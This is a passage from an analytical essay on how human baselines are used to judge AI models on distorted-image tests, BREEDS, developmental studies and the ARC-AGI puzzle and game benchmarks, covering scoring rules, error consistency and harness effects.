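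| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the pictures are therefore solvable. The large gains are further evidence that the pictures were new to the models, since a model that had already seen many like them would have had less to learn. By that reasoning, Luminance Checkerboard was the least novel, because ViT-H already scored 88.2% on it.

The fine-tuned ViT-H scored lower on Luminance Checkerboard than another model that was not fine-tuned, which reached 98.6%. The fine-tuned scores are therefore not an upper bound, although Li and colleagues call them one and say no normal model can be expected to reach them.

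The averages also hide some pictures that may be impossible to identify. At the strongest level of Stickers, where the patches cover about 92% of the object, the fine-tuned model got only 14.3% right, compared with 47.7% at the strongest level of Mosaic. These figures are approximate, since the published scores for the five levels of Stickers average 61% rather than the 67.4% in the table. More training might have raised the scores, but nobody has shown that most of the hardest Stickers pictures contain enough information to identify the object.

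Where the fine-tuned model did succeed, it may not have recognised the object. Boats usually float on water, so a strip of blue between the stickers can be enough to guess "boat". Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model and some of the others used such background cues. A correct guess from the background can mislead a designer who wants to know whether a model can recognise a mostly hidden object.

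### Where people and models stood

The best model beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. On the other two, the best person led by 4.4 points (Mosaic) and half a point (Glitched). Either lead could be due to chance, because with 300 pictures per person, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, and the best of about six people will usually have been a little lucky. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people still beat every model.

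The general-purpose models in the study beat the average person, but by less than the best model did. Over all six distortions, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, averaged 50.2%. The average person scored 47.0% and the best model 67.5%.

The study doesn't report how well people did on undistorted photographs, so we can't calculate the human drop or the excess drop. We can only compare how accurate people and models were on the distorted pictures.

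### What a lower human score can still show

If people score 40% on a set of pictures, well above the 6% expected from guessing, many of the pictures must contain the answer. This remains true when a model scores 81%, but the human score is then a poor guide to how many pictures are solvable. On Geometric Shapes, the fine-tuned model got 89.8% right, while the best person got 40.4%. Someone who had only the human score might suspect that more than half of the pictures were impossible.

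A human score that is too low can also hide a model's failures. On Vertical Lines, the best model scored 58.2%, about 3 points above the best person, so the comparison with people shows no problem to fix. But the same model scored 35 points below the fine-tuned model, which shows that a much higher score is possible. On Mosaic, the best model scored 4 points below the best person and 27 below the fine-tuned model.

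However, some of the larger shortfalls may not be failures, because the fine-tuned model was trained on the distortions. No test of people or models has shown how much of the 35 points can be gained without such training.

Average scores can still hide a model's failures on individual images that people find trivial. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a fish for a dog at the mildest level of Mosaic, and described the dog's head and front legs. Li and colleagues give this as one of several such cases.

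On Geometric Shapes, the average person was right 34.3% of the time and the best model was wrong 19% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the person would be right and the model wrong on 6.5% of the pictures (0.343 × 0.19). A developer could learn a lot from those pictures, but LAION-C has only one human answer for each, and a single correct answer may be a lucky guess. The model-vs-human data are better suited to finding such cases because at least four people saw each picture.

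### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Error consistency, which HumanVQA used to compare mistakes under different viewing conditions, summarises such comparisons in one number. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with networks. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

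expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so they agree on 68. If they instead share 8 errors, both are right on 68 pictures, they agree on 76, and κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If they shared all 20 errors, κ would be 1.

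Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate observers, we would expect a κ of 0.25 if the second copied the first on a quarter of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

On LAION-C, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to about 0.4. If two observers each get 80 of 100 images right, this means they share between 4 and about 10 of their 20 errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reach their high scores using different strategies than people do. The background cues fit that explanation, but error consistency is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems.

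Error consistency (κ) can't be high when a person's and a model's accuracies differ a lot. If a person gets 50% right and a model 90%, κ is at most 0.2, even if the person also misses every picture the model misses. On Luminance Checkerboard, where the average person scored 53.1% and the best model 98.6%, the limit is 0.03. As models become much more accurate than people, κ will be low whatever strategies the models use.

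Mixing easy and hard pictures, by contrast, raises κ. Suppose two observers are both 95% accurate on mild distortions and 15% accurate on strong ones, and their errors are unrelated at each strength. Pooling equal numbers of both gives a κ of 0.65, only because both observers fail more often on the strong distortions. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues avoided this by calculating κ separately for each strength and then averaging. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with the list of all human answers. If they pooled the strengths, some of the agreement they found arose because models and people both did worse on the harder pictures, rather than because they see similarly.

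The model-vs-human scores show that a more accurate model does not necessarily make more human-like errors. The last row, for a much larger model, comes from the later leaderboard on the project page, bethgelab's *modelvshuman*.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on distorted pictures (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
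| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ViT-22B (384-pixel version) | 4 billion | 79.8 | 0.258 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the original 52 models, but its errors were less like people's than ResNet-50's were. On the 12 datasets where models outperformed people, more robust models did not make more human-like errors, but on the five where people did better, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Models that are catching up with people on those five are mostly doing so by no longer making mistakes that people avoid.

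People agree with one another more than with any of these models, with a κ of about 0.39, partly because their accuracies are closer to each other's than to the models'. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals and found that the gap between people and models is probably real, but many of the differences between models could be due to chance. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% interval for a single κ can be about 0.2 wide, so the difference between 0.281 and 0.258 is too small to rank two models by. Klein and colleagues advise choosing pictures that people get right about half the time, because κ then still measures the share of copied answers even when the models' accuracies differ.

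Models often agree closely with each other. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.74, while two ResNet-50s trained on different datasets reached only 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. Failure by many models is therefore weak evidence that a picture is impossible to classify, because the models may all have learned the same misleading cue.

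Some researchers now use the human answers mainly to measure how human-like a model is. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks both to name the object in a picture and to model what pictures look like, and varied the balance between the two goals. Networks that mixed the two goals were the most human-like on all six tests, including error consistency on distorted pictures. This is useful to people who study vision, but it is a different aim from robustness. A model can become more human-like by making more of the mistakes people make, and a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to prefer that.

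### A test on which people still led

Human baselines can still expose failures if researchers find shifts that people handle better than models do. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on pictures of everyday objects with parts of their outlines erased, leaving either short line segments or dots. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 12 classes, so guessing would score 8.3%.

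People and most models were nearly perfect on full-colour photographs and complete outlines, so both could do the task without the shift. The table shows accuracy on broken outlines at three levels, taken from curves the researchers fitted to the scores. The last column is for models whose last layer the researchers replaced and trained on 120 labelled broken outlines of the same kind.

| Fragments shown (% of maximum) | People (%) | Models without extra training (%) | Models with a retrained last layer (%) |
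|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 7 | 25 |
| 35 | 52 | 11 | 35 |
| 100 | 83 | 15 | 44 |

With all the fragments present, people recognised most objects, while the typical model without extra training did little better than chance. This is the pattern the two-part check is meant to detect, since the human scores show that at least four-fifths of the pictures are solvable and most models failed on them. Retraining the last layer helped, but the average model still scored about 40 points below people, so much of the failure came from features that did not capture the broken outlines well.

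Models trained on more pictures did much better than the typical model, and those trained on about five billion began to approach human performance. GPT-4o, without any extra training, performed almost as well as people. Lonnqvist and colleagues had made the test pictures and had not yet published them, so GPT-4o could not have trained on them, though it may have trained on similar drawings.

GPT-4o already showed little or no failure on the broken outlines in 2025, even though most of the other models failed on them. Newer general-purpose models may well have overtaken people on this test too. Anyone claiming that people outperform models on a shift therefore needs to name the models and the date, and to give the best model's score as well as the average.

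## Does people's prior experience spoil the comparison?

The models in the BREEDS study were trained on sloth bears and American black bears, and polar bears appeared only in the test. Nearly all of the annotators had surely seen a polar bear before. The target items were new to the models but mostly familiar to the annotators, so the test may not have measured the same thing in both groups.

Human studies rarely control for participants' prior experience. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, the Plymouth study of ObjectNet, assumed that participants already knew the categories and tested them without training.

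A test-taker's answer to a target item may depend on the item itself, the source examples, and whatever the test-taker learned beforehand. Human success shows that these three together are enough. A model trained from scratch has only the first two, and human success doesn't show that those are enough unless people's earlier learning made no difference.

### Two people and a parking meter

Suppose two BREEDS annotators see a group of watches and a group of fences, and then have to decide which group a photograph of a parking meter belongs to. The benchmark counts parking meters as timepieces. The first annotator has used parking meters and knows they count minutes, so she puts the photograph with the watches. The second has never come across one, so he sees a metal post beside a road and puts it with the fences.

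The benchmark would count the second annotator's answer as wrong, but the answer is reasonable given the source examples. If a model made the same mistake, the most likely explanation would be that pictures of watches don't show what a parking meter is for.

A polar bear is different, because someone who had seen only black bears could probably classify it from its shape. The human score doesn't show this difference, since people who already know both things will classify both correctly.

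Despite this objection, the first annotator's success shows that the photograph is clear enough and that the label makes sense to an informed person, though not that anyone could learn the grouping from the source examples.

### What hiding the group names removes

Santurkar and colleagues hid the names of the groups to keep people's prior knowledge of the visual world from affecting the test.

Hiding the category names stops people from sorting by definition, as they might if they read the word "timepiece". But after a few pictures of sloth bears and black bears, most people will think "bears", and they already know that a polar bear is one. They use the source examples to recognize which familiar category the researchers mean, whereas a model has to learn the category from those examples. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* similarly argues that drivers can't separate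 what they know about pedestrians from the rest of their knowledge.

The study's control with source images doesn't help here, because people know black bears as well as polar bears. Researchers could easily run another control by giving new participants the 12 target photographs without any source examples and asking them to sort the pictures into two groups. If these participants separated the bears from the apes as well as the original annotators did, the source examples had contributed little.

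Researchers could also ask annotators afterwards which objects they had recognised. If annotators score 95% overall and 98% on the four-fifths of pictures whose objects they recognised, they must have scored 83% on the rest. That 83% is a better guide to how well the source examples teach the grouping, though it is still imperfect because the objects people fail to recognise may also be the hardest to see.

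### Figures nobody had seen before

Inventing the objects is a stronger control. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made drawings of an outline surrounded by stray lines. The outline was closed in half of the drawings and had a gap in the other half. People saw two drawings and picked the one with the closed outline. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on the drawings and then classified them one at a time.

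People were right 88.4% of the time with black lines and 90.5% with white lines. The network was right 99.95% of the time with black lines, but fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. Nobody could have recognised these outlines from earlier life, so familiarity with particular objects can't explain why people kept their accuracy.

People did have some relevant experience, though, because they had learned long before the test that a shape stays the same when its colour changes. The network's extra training included only drawings with black lines. Testing people on invented objects stops them from relying on what they know about particular objects, but they can still use what they know about how objects vary, and no experiment on adults can prevent that.

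### Chicks that had seen one object

Researchers can control almost everything an animal has seen. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Wood with 35 chicks that hatched in darkness. For a week, the only object in each chick's chamber was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen.

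In the second week, one screen showed this object and another showed an unfamiliar one. Chicks become attached to an object they see early in life, so Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The chicks recognised their object from 11 new viewpoint ranges, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

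These chicks generalised from source experience alone, which the BREEDS annotators could not demonstrate. But the chicks' task was much simpler than BREEDS, with two objects and no categories. Chicks also hatch with brains shaped by evolution, which may provide some of what a network gets from training.

Pandey and colleagues then built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained networks on 10,000 unlabelled images from each of four versions of it. These networks also learned features that distinguished the objects from new viewpoints. But to measure this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on some of the test images and tested it on others, so the networks got help from target data that the chicks did not get, much like the BREEDS models with a retrained last layer.

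The chicks' ability depended partly on experience, and the kind of experience mattered as well as the amount. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks raised with line drawings of objects performed at chance even after more than 100 hours with the drawings.

### Children and distorted photographs

The objection also applies to distorted images. Few people have seen a photograph covered in random black and white dots, but adults have had decades of practice looking through rain and fog. If that practice is what makes people robust, young children should cope much worse with distortion than adults.

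*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, another saw pictures distorted to look blurry, and a third saw pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

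Children aged 4 to 6 were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures. But as the distortion increased, they lost about the same share of their accuracy as adults did, or only slightly more. They also did better than networks trained on ImageNet on distorted pictures.

Much of the youngest children's shortfall came from particular categories. They recognised undistorted aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did, but only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with adults' 97%. Experience therefore seems to matter more for knowing what kinds of object exist than for recognising objects despite noise. If so, the objection is more serious for BREEDS, which tests new kinds of object, than for tests that distort familiar ones.

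### How many images has a child seen?

Huber and colleagues estimated this by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. By their figures, a five-year-old has been awake for about 99.4 million seconds and makes 2.56 fixations per second, which gives

99.4 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million fixations.

Successive fixations often show nearly the same scene, so the researchers divided this number by 3 (roughly one new image every second) and by 24 (roughly one every eight seconds) to get a more plausible range. The table compares the estimates with four networks, which usually go through their training images several times.

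| Learner | Images (millions) | Counting every fixation or repeat (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 11–85 | 254 |
| Children aged 13–15 | 32–259 | 779 |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 | 115 |
| BiT-M | 14 | 420 |
| SWSL | 940 | 978 |
| SWAG | 3,600 | 7,200 |

SWAG was about as accurate on the more distorted pictures as the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had processed nine images for every fixation they had made. BiT-M compares better with people. It was about as accurate as a six- or seven-year-old and had trained on about as many different images as a child that age has seen, by the lower estimate, though it went through them 30 times.

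The estimates are rough. Huber and colleagues also give a minimum of 4.2 million images for a five-year-old, which they describe as one new image per minute, but 99.4 million seconds is only 1.7 million minutes. Correcting this would make children look even more efficient. On the other hand, they used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which probably raised people's scores relative to the networks'.

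Counting images also doesn't measure their quality. Children see objects move, handle them and choose where to look. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* trained models on what toddlers looked at during play. A single 12-minute session was enough for them to learn to recognise objects from different viewpoints, and models trained on what adults looked at did significantly worse.

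The study of children makes it unlikely that people need decades of practice to cope with distortion, but it can't show that they need none, because the youngest participants were four. The journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* acknowledges that four is already quite old for developmental research.

### Practice with noisy pictures

Other evidence suggests that people do learn to recognise objects through noise. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained 20 adults on 800 noisy pictures over four sessions. Each picture began as pure noise and gradually became clearer until the person felt ready to name the object. After training, participants could recognise new pictures through more noise than before.

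In a second experiment, 16 people practised only on animals and another 16 only on inanimate objects such as teapots and jeeps. Both groups improved on new pictures of the kind they had practised on, but neither improved significantly on the other kind.

Unlike people, networks trained only on clear pictures became somewhat better at noisy objects after practising on noisy animals, and vice versa. But when Jang and Tong first trained the networks on mildly noisy pictures of both, further practice helped only with the kind practised, as it had with people. Jang and Tong infer that people had already gained a general tolerance of noise from everyday conditions such as rain and snow.

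That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Two learners can improve in the same way for different reasons, and training adults doesn't show how four-year-olds became robust. The experiments show that a few hundred examples can raise human scores on some categories but not others. Prior experience may therefore inflate a human baseline unevenly, which is another reason to report scores by category.

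Xu and colleagues point out that people have no finite, controlled set of training data, so it is unclear what "out of distribution" means for them. They therefore ranked distortions by human accuracy, which doesn't require deciding what is new to people. But the ranking doesn't separate distortions that remove little information from those that people have had practice with.

### What a system knows and what it shows

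People and models differ in more than experience. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall and to lack only the control to hold on to them.

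Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each.

One of his examples concerns patterns of visual noise that networks confidently label as objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that a picture showed only a pattern. Earlier researchers had called these images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" and took the networks' answers as a sign that machines see very differently from people. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference came from restricting the networks' answers.

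Hiding the group names in BREEDS was also an attempt to place a machine's limitation on people. Experimenters can easily restrict the answers people can give, but they can't remove people's prior knowledge.

The distinction also applies to models. As retraining their last layers showed, the BREEDS models had learned more than their target scores suggested.

### Five checks for a fair comparison

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for researchers who want to explain why people and machines perform differently:

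1. Isolate the property that is supposed to cause the difference, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the test conditions as similar as possible, and state any differences that remain, including lifelong experience.
3. Don't assume that a mechanism is necessary because it is sufficient.
4. Test whether the finding holds for other tasks and data.
5. Watch for human bias in designing the test and interpreting the results.

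They used these checks to overturn a conclusion that Firestone had accepted. Kim and colleagues had trained networks to judge whether two invented shapes in a drawing were the same. People find this easy, but the networks scored at or near chance. Kim and colleagues suggested that the task probably needs feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, as happens in the brain. Firestone considered this a real and deep difference between people and machines.

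Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, which has no such feedback, and it did well on all the same-different problems in the set. It needed only 28,000 training images, while Kim and colleagues had used a million. The new network was larger than the old ones and had already been trained on ImageNet, so a lack of experience may partly explain the earlier failure.

With only 1,000 training images, the network did worse on same-different problems than on problems about position. Funke and colleagues say that even this isn't evidence of a flaw in the network, because people take the test after a lifetime of practice. A human visual system that had to learn the task from scratch might have just as much trouble.

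The second check also overturned Ullman and colleagues' conclusion that people recognise small image fragments using features that machines lack. They had cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71, while the score of computer vision systems fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. But Ullman and colleagues had chosen those crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used a network to choose the crops, its own score fell by 0.99, which shows that networks can also fail abruptly, but on different fragments from people.

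Human bias can also make people look better than they are. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. An example would be claiming that the BREEDS annotators learned a category from 20 photographs, when they had known it since childhood.

### Does it matter how people learned?

One reply to the objection is that users care whether a system works, regardless of how it learned. Santurkar and colleagues motivate their benchmark with the examples of self-driving cars in unexpected weather and medical systems used with different diagnostic equipment. If a human driver would see a pedestrian in the snow and a car's software would not, the software is worse than the driver it replaces. The driver's years of experience don't make the failure acceptable, because that experience is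 part of what makes the driver a safe alternative.

This reply works for practical conclusions. If a model fails on target items that people get right, it falls short of a standard people can meet, and developers have good reason to fix it.

The reply doesn't show that the model learned badly from its source data, that people would have learned better from the same examples, or that a better training method could close the gap without more data. Firestone describes a case where a difference between networks and people came from the training data. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to classify objects by texture, while people used shape. When researchers retrained networks on pictures whose textures no longer matched the objects, the networks began to use shape too.

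The practical standard also has to apply to models as well as people. If it doesn't matter how people came to know polar bears, a developer may add polar bears to the training data and count the problem as solved. BREEDS rules this out because its unseen animals represent unexpected cases that nobody can collect in advance. But a real unexpected case may be new to people too, and the annotators' success with animals they already knew is weak evidence of how well they would handle something new.

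## Does the check work for tests of reasoning on new tasks?

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be new to both people and models. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. The designers write puzzles meant to be unlike any training data and keep only those that people can solve, which rules out impossible puzzles as an explanation for a model's failure.

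A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of small grids with coloured cells. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. The rules use basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects that keep their shape, and the tasks contain no language.

### A target without a source

BREEDS and ImageNetV2 each have source items to compare with the target items. The ARC-AGI tests have no matching set of familiar puzzles, so we have H_T without H_S and can't calculate a human drop. If people solve two-thirds of the puzzles, that shows the puzzles are solvable, but we can't tell how much the novelty lowered their score, because they might have solved 70% or 95% of equally complicated puzzles of a kind they knew.

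ARC-AGI-2 does allow a narrower comparison. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) divided the evaluation tasks into one public set and two hidden ones, with average human accuracy within a percentage point across the three. Because people's drop from the public set to the hidden ones is close to zero by design, a model that does much better on the public tasks has an excess drop. But this drop would mostly reflect how much the model's training had included the public tasks, not how well it copes with new rules.

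### Every task solved, a third of attempts failed

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. Each person received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for every task solved. 68% of tasks had one test grid to complete, and the rest had more. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and got 62% right.

A task went forward only if at least two people, working independently, solved one or more of its test grids within their first two tries. The researchers also had two outside testers complete every task in the three evaluation sets. They report that at least two members of the public solved each task in the finished benchmark, but that some tasks in the separate training set had not been fully tested.

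People therefore solved every task, but the average person scored around 60%. The exact average depends on what one counts. The 62% figure includes candidate tasks that the researchers later threw out. On the tasks they kept, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are first grouped by task.

A panel can reach 100% even when none of its members comes close. For example, suppose five people each try the same five tasks.

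| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 60% |
| B | – | solved | solved | solved | – | 60% |
| C | – | – | solved | solved | solved | 60% |
| D | solved | – | – | solved | solved | 60% |
| E | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |

Each person on the panel solved three of the five tasks, a score of 60%. But three people solved each task, so all five tasks pass the two-person rule and the panel as a whole scores 100%.

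In May 2025, comparing models with the panel or with the average person made no difference, because the best models scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. The choice matters now that models score much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's public competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24% for the previous winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available language model, four graphics cards and no internet access. Someone who took 100% as the human score would conclude that people were still ahead of both entries.

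The average is probably lower than the same people would have scored with more time and a reason to persist. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a person looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. People earned $5 for each solved task and had only 90 minutes, so they had an incentive to skip hard tasks and look for easier ones. Some of the failures are therefore tasks that people chose not to work on.

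### What two solvers can prove

Two people who independently draw the correct grid for an ARC-AGI-2 task have almost certainly found the rule, because a grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. Requiring two correct answers therefore protects well against puzzles with no solution, like the river crossings that spoiled an earlier test of reasoning. The same requirement would provide only weak evidence on a test with ten options, where guessers are often right.

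The check does little to exclude puzzles that most people can't do. Suppose ten people try each candidate task, and a task passes if at least two of them solve it. A task that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing, and a task that one in five can solve has a 62% chance. A designer who writes enough candidates will end up with many such tasks and can truthfully describe them all as solved by people.

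The rule doesn't remove ambiguous tasks either. If the examples fit two rules equally well and half of all people choose each, there is a 99% chance that at least two of ten people will give the expected answer. Allowing two tries helps, because someone who notices both rules can submit both answers.

### Games without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which its designers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and how to win by trying things, over a series of increasingly hard levels. The games avoid letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games.

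*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that the foundation recruited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco without selecting for any skill. Participants had 90 minutes to play a sequence of games, with up to 30 minutes for each, and could play each game only once. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while the foundation's article on the data, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458 participants.

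About ten people tried each game. The designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or discarded the rest. They also required that automated players pressing random keys for a million steps fail every level after the easy first one, so luck is again an unlikely explanation.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished another. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The designers say the hidden games, which they use to score models, are significantly harder for both people and AI.

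These figures make it hard to accept the foundation's phrase "easy for humans" without qualification. But many of those who failed got most of the way. In the game code-named bp35, only 2 of 14 people finished all nine levels, but at least ten completed six or more. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, which means many people gave up long before the time limit, perhaps to earn $5 more quickly elsewhere.

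The rules for counting attempts probably raised the success rate a little. An ARC-AGI-3 attempt counted only if it included more than 30 actions, so people who left a game almost immediately were not recorded as failures, although they would have been in ARC-AGI-2. The researchers also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

### Scoring by number of actions

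A model can eventually finish some games by trying everything. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores how many actions it needs, compared with people. Let *h* be the human reference for a level and *a* the number of actions the model takes. The model's score for that level is

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the reference on a level gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for any length of time between them. Uncompleted levels score zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

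The result depends heavily on whose actions supply *h*. Suppose five people finish a level, in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions.

| Human reference | Reference actions | Score of a model that takes 20 actions | Score of a model that takes 60 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 12 | 36% | 4% |
| Second-best person | 15 | 56% | 6% |
| Median person | 20 | 100% | 11% |

ARC Prize first used the second-best person as the baseline, then switched to the median. It had found at least one level where players had to make an early choice without enough information to choose well, and that choice decided whether they could still finish in the fewest moves. A lucky person could set a standard that good reasoning alone would not reach. The foundation says the switch, together with a higher cap on level scores, raised scores by only about half a point. But as the table shows, the choice of baseline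 matters far more for a model that plays about as efficiently as people than for one that is far behind.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also takes its "median person" from only the people who completed the level, not everyone tested, and when their number is even it uses the slower of the middle two. Where 2 of 12 people reached the end of a game, the reference for the last level is the slower of those two, who is still among the best of the dozen at that game, whereas in a game that everyone finished, the reference is an ordinary player. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 objects that the human reference may be close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others, so the same score can represent quite different achievements.

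Under these rules the average participant would not score 100%. In the public game ka59, three of the ten players completed all seven levels, one completed six, one completed five, two completed one, and three completed none. Even if all ten had played as efficiently as the reference, the cap for unfinished levels would limit their average score to 44%. A model that scores 60% on such a game may therefore be doing better than most of the people who tried it.

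### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best model on the hidden games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The gap between human and model performance was nearly as large as possible, so ARC-AGI-3 easily passed the two-part check.

Some of that failure came from the test setup. A model plays through a *harness*, a program that sends it the current state of the game and passes its moves back. In the standard harness, the model can carry notes from one turn to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this had held back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the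 official leaderboard. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

The foundation later began reporting results with such a "provider adapter" alongside the standard results. The September scores below come from its article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the last three rows come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5 | – |
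| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Which column to compare with people depends on the purpose. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that keeps its reasoning is closer to their situation. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, because it is the same for every model. A harness built for these particular games is different from both. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The designers conclude that such a harness contains human insight into the games it was built on, so they keep those scores off the official leaderboard.

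The jump from 0% to 97.1% also shows how little a developer can learn from a low score about its cause. The model could read the grid and make the moves, but it lacked a suitable strategy or a way to keep track of what it had learned. A developer could not have determined which from the human results.

### When a test is no longer hard for models

People can still solve ARC-AGI-3, but it was hard for the best models for only about six months. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The test no longer fits the designers' guideline for the series, "easy for humans, hard for AI".

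The human results remain useful for weaker models and for the standard harness. Unsolvable games can't explain why Gemini 4 Argon scores only 49.8%, because at least two people finished every game. For models near 100%, the human reference is too low to be informative, because two models can both score 100% even if one needs far fewer actions. The designers have already estimated the fewest actions someone who knows the rules would need to finish each game. A score based on that estimate would separate the two models, though no newcomer could be expected to finish in so few actions.

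Human testing can't confirm that the tasks were new to the model, so it is harder to tell what the high scores show about reasoning on new tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a reason to doubt that the tasks in the earlier tests were new. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC tasks use for them, although its instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The designers infer that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC data. They add that a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions until hardly any new puzzle was unfamiliar.

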